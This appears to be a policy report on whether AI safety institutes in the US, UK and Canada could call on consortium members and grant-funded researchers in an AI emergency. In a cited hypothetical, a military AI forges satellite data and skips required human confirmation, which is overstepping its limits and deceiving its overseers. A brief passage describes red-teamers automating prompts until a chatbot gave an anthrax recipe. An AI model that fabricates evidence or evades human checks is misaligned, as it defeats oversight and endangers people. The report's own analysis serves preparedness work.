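# AI safety institute consortia and research grants as a source of experts in an emergency

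## What is a surge pool, and what turns a list of experts into one?

An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each run one, and each has ties to outside researchers. American companies and universities join the NIST AI Consortium, a membership body of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Canadian researchers receive money through CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation, and in Britain the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) awards grants. These ties exist to support research and standards, but officials might turn to the same people in an AI emergency, meaning a fast-moving event that an AI system causes or worsens and in which a government needs technical answers within hours or days. The people officials could call on form a surge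 pool, which is the group an organisation draws on for extra help when its own staff cannot cope.

Suppose on a Friday evening a language model used by hospitals, banks and several ministries starts giving wrong answers in a pattern nobody saw in testing. Ministers want to know within 72 hours why this is happening and whether to order the model switched off. The government's AI team has to reproduce the fault, read the developer's logs, compare this version of the model with the last one, look for tampering in the training data, and check whether other models share the flaw. If each of these five jobs needs three people per shift, with three shifts a day, the team needs 45 people. It employs about 20, some of whom are not technical.

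*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025), a joint report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, works through a similar case. In it, the US Department of Defense runs a system that monitors military threats. The system raises the alert level for two task forces in the Indo-Pacific, supports this with forged satellite data, and skips the required confirmation by human analysts. Outside experts find the cause, which an operator who watched only the alerts could not have worked out. The system's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, have drifted during months of learning from live data, so it treats minor exercises as the first signs of a full-scale attack.

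### Surge capacity, latent pool and standing reserve

Surge capacity is the extra people or resources an organisation can quickly bring in when demand exceeds what its permanent staff can handle. Whether an outside expert adds to it depends as much on the arrangements for calling on her as on her knowledge.

A university researcher might study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours in a model that a secret trigger switches on, in a laboratory that holds a government research grant. If an emergency began on a Friday night, an official who knows her papers might phone her, and she might agree to help. She belongs to a latent pool, a group of experts who have a tie to a government body for some other purpose, such as research. Officials might ask them for help in an emergency, but they have not agreed in advance to give it.

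If she had agreed in writing a year earlier to answer such a call, and the government had already settled her pay and legal status, vetted her and trained her, she would be part of a standing reserve. Her agreement would include call-up terms, which set out who can call up whom, how quickly, for what work and at whose expense.

Her skill is the same either way, but she adds to surge capacity that Friday only if she is at work, with access to the logs, early enough to matter. If she is in a latent pool, she may still get there through luck and goodwill. Even if she is in a standing reserve, she may be unavailable, for example because she is on a long flight, but the reserve gives officials a reasonable basis for planning on her arrival.

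### Why the permanent teams are small

Much of an institute's work is red-teaming, which means attacking models to find their weaknesses. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts who used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. UK AISI also measures how well models carry out cyberattacks, and it passes its findings to the companies and to Britain's security agencies. Its American counterpart, US CAISI, started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of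 foreign models.

People who can do this work are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than a government can. UK AISI's staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, raised the same problem with a House committee in July 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted US CAISI to be able to recruit people for "tours of duty" and said that this takes money. Congress had given the centre $10 million in each of three successive years.

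O'Brien and colleagues give the best figure for US CAISI's size, slightly over 20 staff in late 2025. It has probably not grown much since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures and the lack of a permanent leader. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of plans to move three of the centre's senior officials. If the staff still numbers in the twenties, those three are more than a tenth of the staff.

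UK AISI is several times larger than US CAISI. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at UK AISI in May 2026, but the total is probably higher, because the institute claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times US CAISI's and its funding at almost six times. The Associated Press puts the funding at eight times US CAISI's. The two outlets may differ because Transformer counts a government loan to US CAISI on top of the $10 million.

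Recent coverage of the Canadian AI Safety Institute focuses on funding. BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* reported a federal pledge of $50 million in June 2026, and Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported another $2 million, for cybersecurity research, in December. Neither figure can be used to work out a headcount, because part of the institute's research takes place outside it, in the programme that CIFAR runs.

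### The case for drawing on outsiders

O'Brien and colleagues want government to build permanent capacity as well as a surge pool, but they doubt that permanent staff could cover a crisis. They argue that keeping hundreds of specialists on salaries that compete with industry would cost too much, and that the pay ceilings in existing hiring law would probably forbid it. Some arithmetic supports their point about cost. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to put US CAISI into law, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year, ten times its present appropriation. If all of that went to 300 staff, with nothing left for computing, each would get about $333,000, which is still less than the packages that UK AISI's recruits turned down.

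Their second argument is that most of the people with the most current understanding of AI work outside government. The field changes so fast that these are the people who build and study the newest models. Frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. Others work at universities, at specialised non-profits such as Redwood Research, and at federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, whose staff often already hold security clearances. Emergencies also differ, and a government that can call on outsiders can choose experts to fit the event instead of guessing years ahead which posts to fill.

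The claim that most of the expertise lies outside government rests on interviews and public information, and O'Brien and colleagues call any map of the outside experts a best guess. They also could not estimate how many AI specialists the National Security Agency has, and one interviewee told them that the Department of Energy's national laboratories have more expertise than people generally realise. The government may therefore have more of the talent than their report suggests. That would not help much over a weekend, because agencies often don't know what technical staff other agencies have, and nobody keeps a full list of the AI security specialists who hold clearances.

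The argument is also weaker for Britain than for the United States. An institute with more than 100 technical staff could fill the 45 places in the Friday case for three days by stopping its other work. But it would run short in a longer emergency, or in one that required a skill few of its staff have.

### What kinds of people

O’Brien and colleagues sort AI security talent into eight categories. An appendix adds a ninth, security engineering, for people who protect data centres and stored weights. The report lists the categories that each of its seven crisis scenarios would require, and the last column below shows how many of those lists include each category.

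| Kind of expert | Work in a crisis | Scenarios, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Stress-test the model and trace the bad behaviour across versions | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out what is happening inside the model and how to control it | 6 |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Break up collusion or feedback spirals between models | 4 |
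| Engineering, hardware implementation and monitoring | Track computing use, roll the model back or shut it down | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Remove backdoors and secure the weights | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Find contaminated data and trace its origin | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against published standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Block prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and secure its interface | 0 |

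The counts depend on the choice of scenarios, which have no assigned probabilities. The zero is odd because one scenario begins with an attacker using prompts to get past a model's safeguards. The top row is still informative. The institutes' own staff do evaluation and red-teaming every day, so a surge in any of these crises would mainly add more people with those skills, along with some who have rarer ones. The misbehaving military system scenario, which is closest to the Friday case, requires the first six kinds of expertise at once.

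Some emergencies also need people who know both AI and another field. Interviewees told O'Brien and colleagues that experts with deep knowledge of both AI and biology, or AI and cybersecurity, are extremely rare. Without them, a biologist and a machine-learning engineer may spend the first days of a crisis learning each other's vocabulary.

### Six conditions

Even if the right kind of expert is somewhere in the country, six things must be true for her to be at work by Saturday morning.

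1. The institute knows her by name. The NIST AI Consortium had grown to about 280 members by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, but those members are organisations. A duty officer who finds a university on the list still has to discover whom to phone there. Lists of individuals go out of date too, since researchers in this field change jobs often.

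2. She has the skill that this emergency requires. An expert on tricking chatbots may be of little use when the fault lies in corrupted training data, and O’Brien and colleagues warn that government hiring managers often cannot judge such specialised skills quickly.

3. She has agreed to respond. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* is a web form through which AI experts can put themselves forward for federal jobs, guest research and other arrangements. It yields names, and perhaps very good ones. But expressing an interest in working with a centre is no promise to drop everything for it at a weekend.

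4. Her employer can release her. A crisis that makes her valuable to the government is likely to make her valuable at work as well. If her company built the misbehaving model, or one like it, her managers will want her on their own investigation.

5. The government can engage her and give her access lawfully and quickly. Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Citizenship can rule her out altogether, because classified work requires a clearance that generally only US citizens can get, and most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Shares are another obstacle. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Few people would do that for three days' work.

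6. She has practised with the team. Former officials told O’Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to failures of coordination. Experts who have never trained together may not know who gives the orders or what their own role is, and they can use up much of a 72-hour deadline finding out.

The sixth condition is less strict than the others. An expert who has never practised with the team will be slow, but one who fails any of the first five conditions will probably be absent or unable to help. If 80 per cent of the people on a list met each condition, and the conditions were independent, about 33 in every 100 would meet the first five and 26 would meet all six. The conditions are probably not independent, though. The private sector has the highest concentration of the skills needed, and its people are also the most likely to hold shares that create a conflict of interest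 and to have employers who want to keep them. The most skilled people on the list may therefore be the hardest to get.

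## What does membership of the NIST AI Consortium commit anyone to do?

An American official who needed help with the faulty hospital and bank model on that Friday evening might look first at the member list of the NIST AI Consortium. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as several small organisations that specialise in testing frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. They all joined to do research with NIST on how to measure AI systems. NIST does not ask them, in the founding notice or its current rules, to respond to an emergency, and some of the rules would slow down a member that wanted to.

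### How the consortium began, went quiet and restarted

NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 2 November 2023. The consortium was to help carry out the executive order on safe AI that President Biden had signed three days earlier. NIST gave it nine tasks, most of which would take months or years. Members would help write guidelines for developing AI safely, design benchmarks for harmful capabilities, work out good methods of red-teaming and find ways to authenticate digital content, among other things. The task closest to emergency work is building test environments and making them available, because a response team needs somewhere to run a faulty model.

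NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The first member list, published that February, has about 225 entries, a few of them provisional. Membership later passed 280, still less than half the number of letters.

NIST also collected statements from members about why they joined, many of which are about standards, trust and responsible development. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wanted to advance the science of evaluation. Civic Hacker, a technology company, promised personnel, software, prototypes and memos. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, offered its experience of national security and of attacks on machine-learning systems. That experience would be useful in a crisis, but the company is no longer on the member list.

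It is hard to establish what the members then did together. NIST had promised the work would be "open and transparent", yet FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the agency had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST now says it is restarting a working group on chemical and biological security, so at least one working group existed.

In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute, the consortium's host, in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. In June, NIST was not accepting letters of interest. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST convene the consortium to develop a science of AI measurement. This was still a plan in March 2026, when NIST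 (2026) listed a "re-envisioned" consortium under the heading "Looking Ahead" in slides for an advisory committee.

The missing records don't prove that nothing happened, since members could have met in private. In its May 2026 notice, NIST (2026) described the consortium's research as ongoing. Two months later, though, the agency told members in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests that the work had stopped.

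NIST relaunched the consortium on 29 May 2026 with a new name and a wider purpose. It wants the consortium to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and to promote the use of AI systems developed in the United States. In 2023, the list of skills that members should bring included AI safety and red-teaming. The application page that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 omits both, but adds security vulnerabilities and keeps testing and evaluation. The loss of red-teaming would matter in an emergency, but the wording may have changed more than the membership, because METR and similar organisations are still members.

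On the same day, NIST updated the member list, which now has 190 entries, including a few duplicates. In March the agency had counted more than 290 organisations, and it has not explained the fall. One likely reason is that many existing members have not signed the required amendment accepting the new scope. Some agreements may also have lapsed, and NIST sent the amendment only to members with active ones.

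About 90 of the names on the first list are missing from the October one, including Stanford, Princeton, the AI research group EleutherAI, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Some of these losses are smaller than they look. For example, Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, is no longer listed, but Cisco bought it and is still a member. The October list adds Gray Swan and Irregular, two companies that test how AI models stand up to attack, as well as MITRE and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the only federal body on the list.

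These two page updates are slight evidence of a restart, but neither page mentions a meeting or finished work. In October, the White House gave the question of AI incidents to a different body, a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force, after the president's preferred term for AI. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes the group's first meeting. The group will develop ways for AI laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards).

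### How an organisation joins

An organisation starts by sending a letter of interest through a web form, which NIST estimates takes about five minutes. The applicant describes the expertise it would bring and names a principal investigator, who becomes its main contact for research. It also names a project team of people it expects to take part regularly, or can type "UNKNOWN" if it has not chosen one.

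NIST reviews the letters in batches, probably twice a year, and selects from the complete ones on a first-come, first-served basis. It then screens and verifies each applicant under its internal procedures. Foreign organisations can apply and go through the same screening. Members include the University of Genoa and Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up that makes tools for testing AI systems.

An accepted applicant signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do research together. Someone with the authority to legally bind the organisation must sign it. NIST may offer another kind of agreement to organisations that cannot legally enter into a CRADA. After signing, the organisation can contribute to the task groups that do the consortium's work.

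An organisation that isn't already in the consortium when an emergency happens therefore has almost no chance of joining in time to help. If it has just missed a review, it may wait about six months for the next one, and it must then still go through the screening and sign the contract.

### What the agreement lets each side give

The founding notice cites section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, the federal law on CRADAs. Under that law, a government laboratory can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The outside partner can contribute the same kinds of resources, as well as money.

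For ordinary research this is a reasonable exchange. A company lends some experts, and in return it learns early how NIST thinks about testing and helps shape the standards. In an emergency, the rule leaves the member to cover the cost. If Redwood Research lent three people for two weeks, NIST could give them desks, computing time and colleagues to work with, but under the CRADA it could not pay their salaries or compensate Redwood for the projects they had put aside. Google would hardly notice such a cost, but a small non-profit might. NIST could pay the non-profit only under a separate contract, which somebody would have to negotiate during the crisis unless it already existed.

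The law also requires a CRADA to cover specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. Reproducing a model's fault and tracing its cause could probably count as research on AI measurement. Advice on whether hospitals should switch the model off is harder to describe that way, and a cautious government lawyer might want a different legal basis for it.

The statute bars NIST from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it receives from a partner, and lets it protect commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. A developer would want this kind of assurance before handing over its logs. It would also want to know which other members could see them, which depends on the consortium's agreement.

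NIST gives qualifying applicants a template of that agreement. The founding notice and the 2026 FAQs explain rules on matters such as staffing and publicity, but mention no fixed term, withdrawal procedure or duty to help in an emergency. Such a duty would be a heavy obligation, and NIST would almost certainly have told applicants about it, so its absence from both documents is good evidence, though not proof, that members have no such duty.

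### Adding a specialist on the first day

The rules that most affect how quickly an expert can start are in the FAQs of July 2026. Individuals cannot join, so an independent researcher has to take part through an organisation. Each member must name in its CRADA every person who takes part on its behalf. This includes people who help informally or temporarily, and people who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. A new participant cannot start until NIST has returned a fully signed amendment naming them.

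Suppose a member company that tests AI systems has four people in its CRADA. On Friday evening it learns that the fault in the hospital model may come from corrupted training data. Its specialist in this is not one of the four, so her manager writes to NIST that night to have her added. NIST staff have to verify the change and then issue an amendment, the company's authorised signatory has to sign it, and NIST has to complete it and send it back. If each of these four steps takes one working day, the paperwork runs from Monday to Thursday and the specialist starts on Friday, but the 72 hours that officials had for their decision ended on Monday evening. With offices closed over the weekend, she could start before that deadline only if NIST and the company completed all four steps on Monday, which would leave her just the last few hours.

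One day per step may be optimistic. NIST doesn't say how long these amendments usually take. In July 2026 it told members that it would handle changes to project teams only after it finished the current round of amendments, which covered all the original members with active agreements. A request made then could easily have taken weeks.

The specialist could not avoid the rule by staying at her desk and passing ideas to a colleague who was already in the CRADA. But the rule applies only to the consortium's work, so an official could phone her and ask for help outside it, and she could agree. She would then need another legal basis for the work, and her employer's membership would have contributed little except perhaps her contact details.

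A laboratory has good reason to know who is handling its partners' secrets, so the naming rule makes sense for research that runs for years. The delay comes from how NIST processes the changes. A member could avoid it by naming likely emergency specialists in advance, but NIST asks for the people who will take part regularly, and a member has no particular reason to add others.

NIST also restricts what members may say in public about the consortium. They can use one approved paragraph and share NIST's announcements, and should send NIST a draft before they publish an opinion article or similar piece. These limits could be useful in an emergency, when officials would not want 190 organisations giving their own accounts of a joint investigation. They also help explain why outsiders know so little about what the consortium does.

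### The six task groups

The consortium's planned work gives a fair idea of what its members would have practice in. NIST described six groups when it relaunched the consortium. The last column of the table is a judgement of how each group's work might help in an emergency.

| Task group | Planned work | Possible use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its requirements | An agreed way to test the faulty model |
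| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI | Consistent labelling of harmful answers |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranking of gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Little direct use |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Remedies for leaks, faulty reasoning and openness to attack in language models | People who know how models fail in sensitive government work |
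| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models and systems | Faster reading of a developer's records |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared findings on how to measure AI systems' chemical and biological risks | People who know both AI and biology or chemistry |

The restarted chemical and biological group may be the most valuable of the six in a crisis, because people with deep knowledge of both AI and biology are rare. Its job is to share insights about measurement, not to respond to attacks, but it gives such people a reason to meet. Potential participants on the October member list include RAND, the drug company Merck and Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. SecureBio, an obvious candidate, is not on the list, although it had a separate agreement with US CAISI in March.

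The BENGAL group will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to let analysts use large language models with confidence. In the case of the military monitoring system that raised a false alarm, people from this group would at least have thought about how a model can mislead an intelligence analyst, but they might not have seen inside a classified system.

The annotation group supports NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which evaluates models that outside organisations submit. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, which sets out the terms for those organisations, describes the work as exploratory research and excludes testing for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. A test to decide whether hospitals should stop using a model would be operational, so NIST could not run it under this agreement, even if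 the group's tools were well suited to it.

The May notice covers more topics than the six groups do. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice, lists focus areas that include cybersecurity, high-security data centres and post-deployment monitoring (watching how a model behaves once people are using it). Post-deployment monitoring is the closest to the Friday case, but it is not the main subject of any of the six groups.

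The notice also allows for separate groups on national-security research. According to PolicyRisk, NIST alone would decide which eligible members took part, and those members would have to meet extra security requirements. NIST planned to settle the rules for classified work only after the consortium had launched. Ordinary membership therefore does not admit anyone to these groups, and an official who needed cleared experts on the Friday could not assume that members' staff were ready for classified work.

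US CAISI already leads a taskforce for its own national-security testing, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). In March 2026, NIST listed the taskforce's other members as the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. No companies or universities belong to it. In a classified emergency, officials would probably turn to TRAINS before the consortium.

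### What membership is worth on a Friday night

Membership helps most with the first of the six conditions for getting an outside expert to work by Saturday morning, which is that the institute knows her by name. NIST's files should list a principal investigator for each organisation and, in most cases, a project team. Those files are probably patchy. In July NIST warned members not to sign amendments that named an outdated investigator, and it told organisations that had not received their amendment to search all their inboxes. Employers also chose the people listed for research on measurement and standards. Some may know exactly whom to call about a backdoor, but others may work in the policy department and not know.

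The members' skills vary widely. The list includes METR and Redwood Research, but also the New York Public Library, the National Retail Federation, three law firms and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. All of them have good reasons to care about AI standards, and a standards body benefits from including them. But a duty officer who wrote to every member would reach many organisations that could do nothing about a drifting model.

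An employer's signature helps a little with the next two conditions, the expert's consent and her release from other work, because the employer has accepted that certain people will spend time on NIST's research. But the employer has not promised to free them at a weekend, the experts have not promised to come, and the CRADA gives NIST no way to pay for their time. Some employers would also have a stake in the emergency. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are all members, and one of them could well have built the faulty model. Its staff would be essential witnesses but poor choices for an independent check. NIST's screening applies to organisations, so it does not show whether a particular engineer holds shares in a developer or has a security clearance.

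There is no public record of the consortium ever holding an emergency exercise. The task groups could make up for some of that, because people who have spent a year arguing over a draft standard will know one another's strengths and will probably spend less of the first day of an emergency getting acquainted.

There is still a good case that the consortium gives NIST a head start. Suppose two equally skilled researchers are willing to help, one named in METR's CRADA and the other at a university with no tie to NIST. NIST has already screened METR, found the person who can sign for it and agreed terms for joint research. To use the university researcher, NIST would have to do all of this with her employer during the emergency, or else hire her, which would probably take months. The METR researcher might be able to start that evening if she were free and NIST could treat the search for the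 fault as research within an existing task group, which would take a generous reading of the agreement.

US CAISI has closer ties than these to a few organisations. In March 2026, according to NIST, it had separate agreements with METR, RAND, Scale AI, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois, among others. Such agreements can give it private benchmarks and proprietary data. It also had memoranda of understanding with frontier developers, under which it can get privileged access to models before and after release and permission to try to break their safeguards. In the Friday case these would be more useful than consortium membership, because the team first needs the model itself. An official would do well to start with the short list of organisations that have these agreements, and go to the consortium for skills that nobody on that list has.

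## Whom does Canada's research programme at CIFAR fund, and could the government call on them?

Unlike the NIST consortium, which signs up organisations, the Canadian programme funds named researchers. CIFAR announces each grant winner's name, university and project, so a duty officer in Ottawa could compile a call list in an hour or two. However, the grants pay for research, and their published terms do not oblige recipients to help in an emergency.

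### How the institute divides its research

The Canadian AI Safety Institute belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal innovation department. The government launched it in November 2024 with $50 million over five years (amounts for the Canadian programme are in Canadian dollars). The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes an office inside the department that coordinates policy and deals with foreign institutes. Most of the research takes place elsewhere, in two streams.

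In one stream, the government picks the subjects and the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research agency, carries out the projects. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) gives cybersecurity as an example subject. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 of these projects, on topics including deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models.

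CIFAR runs the other stream, in which researchers propose their own projects. Davidson (2026) calls it the institute's "independent scientific research engine" in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

An official dealing with the faulty hospital model should probably try the NRC first. Its researchers already work for the federal government, so she would not have to hire them, and some of them test models. It is hard to tell how much they could help, because the briefing gives the number of projects but not the number of researchers.

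The balance between the streams may change. Alongside the extra $50 million in the national AI strategy of June 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to expand the institute's ability to evaluate AI models transparently. If the government spends much of that money on employing evaluators directly, it will depend less on grant holders in an emergency. For now, the research programme at CIFAR is the larger part of what outsiders can see of the institute.

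### What the money is for

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement, a contract that gives an outside body federal money for a stated purpose. According to the department's public record, the agreement is worth $27 million and runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. CIFAR invites proposals and passes the money to the winners at their universities.

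According to that record, the purpose of the agreement is to research critical questions in AI safety and improve understanding of the risks. The department expects five results from it:

- new or better scientific knowledge, skills and infrastructure
- collaboration between universities, companies, public bodies and research institutions
- "AI Safety knowledge resources" for Canadian policymakers
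- the development and retention of highly qualified people
- the transfer of knowledge from Canadian research

The expected results do not include emergency advice. The third comes closest, and an hour's briefing outside working hours might count as a knowledge resource on a generous reading. Two weeks of looking for a fault in someone else's model would be much harder to fit in. The record is only a summary, and the full contract could contain an emergency clause, but it would be odd to leave such a duty out of the expected results.

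Training and keeping skilled people probably helps more in an emergency than any clause on advice would, because a government can only call on experts who are still in the country and still in the field. The first grants could together support up to 20 postdoctoral researchers, who run most of the experiments in a laboratory. In a crisis, they might be more useful for hands-on technical work than the professors who supervise them.

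CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, the call for proposals behind the awards of March 2026, requires grant holders to submit a report after the first year and another within 45 days of the project's end. They must also give a short online talk to the programme's research council and present their work at its annual meeting. The call does not require them to advise the government at short notice.

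It also limits what the money can buy. A grant covers the project's direct costs, and pays staff only for the time they spend on the project. A postdoctoral researcher who dropped her project to work on the hospital model could not charge those days to the grant unless CIFAR agreed to treat the work as part of the project. Computing can take up at most 20 per cent of a project's costs, or $14,000 a year on a full grant of $70,000 a year, so the response team would have to find its computing power elsewhere.

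### The awards so far

CIFAR has announced four rounds of funding. The first funds original ideas for a short period, and *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists its ten winners. The second, announced in November, funds two Solution Networks, which are larger teams that develop practical tools (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). The third was part of the Alignment Project, an international research fund led by UK AISI, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes its four Canadian projects. The fourth funds eight sociotechnical projects, which study AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them.

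| Announced | Award | Projects | Amount for each, in Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst grants | 10 | 100,000 for one year |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | 700,000 |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | 165,000 for one year, with a possible second |
| March 2026 | Sociotechnical Catalyst projects | 8 | Up to 70,000 a year for up to two years |

The first two rounds add up to $2.4 million across 12 projects, the same total that Davidson (2026) gives for 2025 in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. All four rounds come to between $4 million and $5 million, less than a fifth of the $27 million. Some of the rest may support Canada's AI institutes, because Davidson also credits the programme with a safety studio at Mila in Montréal and a study of 11 leading models at the Vector Institute in Toronto, and neither is one of the 12 projects.

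CIFAR does not seem to have announced any awards since March 2026. It invited bids for up to three more Solution Networks, on synthetic content and on AI safety in the Global South, with a deadline of 21 April (Memorial University, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*), but it does not appear to have published a list of winners. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security in October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The renewal might lead to more joint grants. The government pledged $2 million for cybersecurity research in December, but it is unclear which stream will get the money.

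Some of the programme's grants have probably ended. The ten awarded in June 2025 were for one year, so unless CIFAR extended them, only 14 of the 24 projects still had funding in December 2026. The researchers still have their expertise, and most have other links to CIFAR. But an official who drew up a call list from current grants would leave out Yoshua Bengio, the programme's most famous researcher.

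### What the teams could do in an emergency

The table sorts all 24 projects by how their teams might help in an emergency. The sorting is a judgement based on CIFAR's short descriptions, and several projects would fit in more than one row.

| Possible help | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find or explain a model's faults | 7 | Gauthier Gidel's automated attacks on language models; Bei Jiang's work on very rare failures |
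| Trace a fault to bad data | 2 | Defences against tampering with stored facts, by Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung |
| Trace disinformation, fake content and persuasion | 5 | CIPHER, a tool for detecting foreign interference, by Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn |
| Make one use of AI safer | 2 | Alán Aspuru-Guzik's safety system for automated chemistry laboratories |
| Advise on institutions and social effects | 5 | Michael Inzlicht's study of artificial empathy in healthcare |
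| Little direct help | 3 | Yonatan Kahn's use of simulated physics data to study how models learn |

Three of the projects in the top row are directly relevant to the hospital model. Gidel, at the Université de Montréal, is building an automatic search for inputs that make a language model misbehave, using methods that researchers first used against image classifiers. The response team could use such a search to find the questions that trigger the wrong answers far faster than by typing prompts by hand.

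The developer might then retrain the model and announce that it has fixed the fault. Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, studies whether such corrective training can be trusted, or whether a model that has drifted from its goals needs more fundamental safeguards. His findings could help ministers decide whether to let hospitals switch the model back on.

They would also want to know how often it still goes wrong. If testers ask the repaired model 10,000 questions and find no errors, a standard rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of tests) puts the upper limit on its error rate at 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If hospitals asked it a million questions a day, it could still give up to 300 wrong answers a day. Jiang, also at Alberta, wants to measure failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch, using statistical tools from other fields that study rare events.

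Bagheri, Tang and Fung work on knowledge graphs, which are structured collections of facts that some AI systems search before answering. If someone has planted false entries in a graph, the system's answers may be wrong even if the model is sound. A team that knows to check the graph first could avoid spending a day examining the model.

The disinformation teams would be more useful in a different emergency, such as a flood of fake videos in the last week of an election. Taylor and McQuinn's system uses AI and human experts to spot foreign campaigns, and they plan to deploy it through a network of civil society groups. Bagheri also co-leads the Solution Network on synthetic content in the courts, with Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo and York University. Its members might help a judge who has to rule quickly on whether a recording is real.

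Social scientists could also help in the hospital case. Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, runs experiments on when a model's apparent sympathy leads people to trust it too much, and plans to help design "circuit breakers" for its use in healthcare. That knowledge could shape how doctors warn patients who have been taking the model's advice, though it would not help anyone find the fault.

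Recent calls have favoured social over technical research. The March 2026 round required the lead researcher to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities, and the call for new Solution Networks excluded purely technical proposals. This suits a programme about AI's effects on society, but it adds few people who could debug a model overnight. The nine projects in the first two rows have 13 named leaders, and six of the projects could each support up to two postdoctoral researchers, for a total of at most 25 people before counting graduate students, compared with 45 places in the Friday case. None of the 24 projects is mainly about defending computer networks or about biological weapons.

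### Who could tell a grant holder to come

If the minister's office phoned Gidel on the Friday night and he refused because he had a paper due, he would have broken no rule. The minister is not his employer. The department could complain to CIFAR, but under the published terms CIFAR could only remind him about his reports and his talk. His university pays his salary and might encourage him to help, but it has no contract with the government that requires it to send him.

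A minister can ask CIFAR for help, and its researchers might well agree if CIFAR's president asked them. The programme also often talks to officials, and Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that one of its goals is to help policymakers focus on what matters in AI safety. But the help would be voluntary, and each researcher would decide how much to give.

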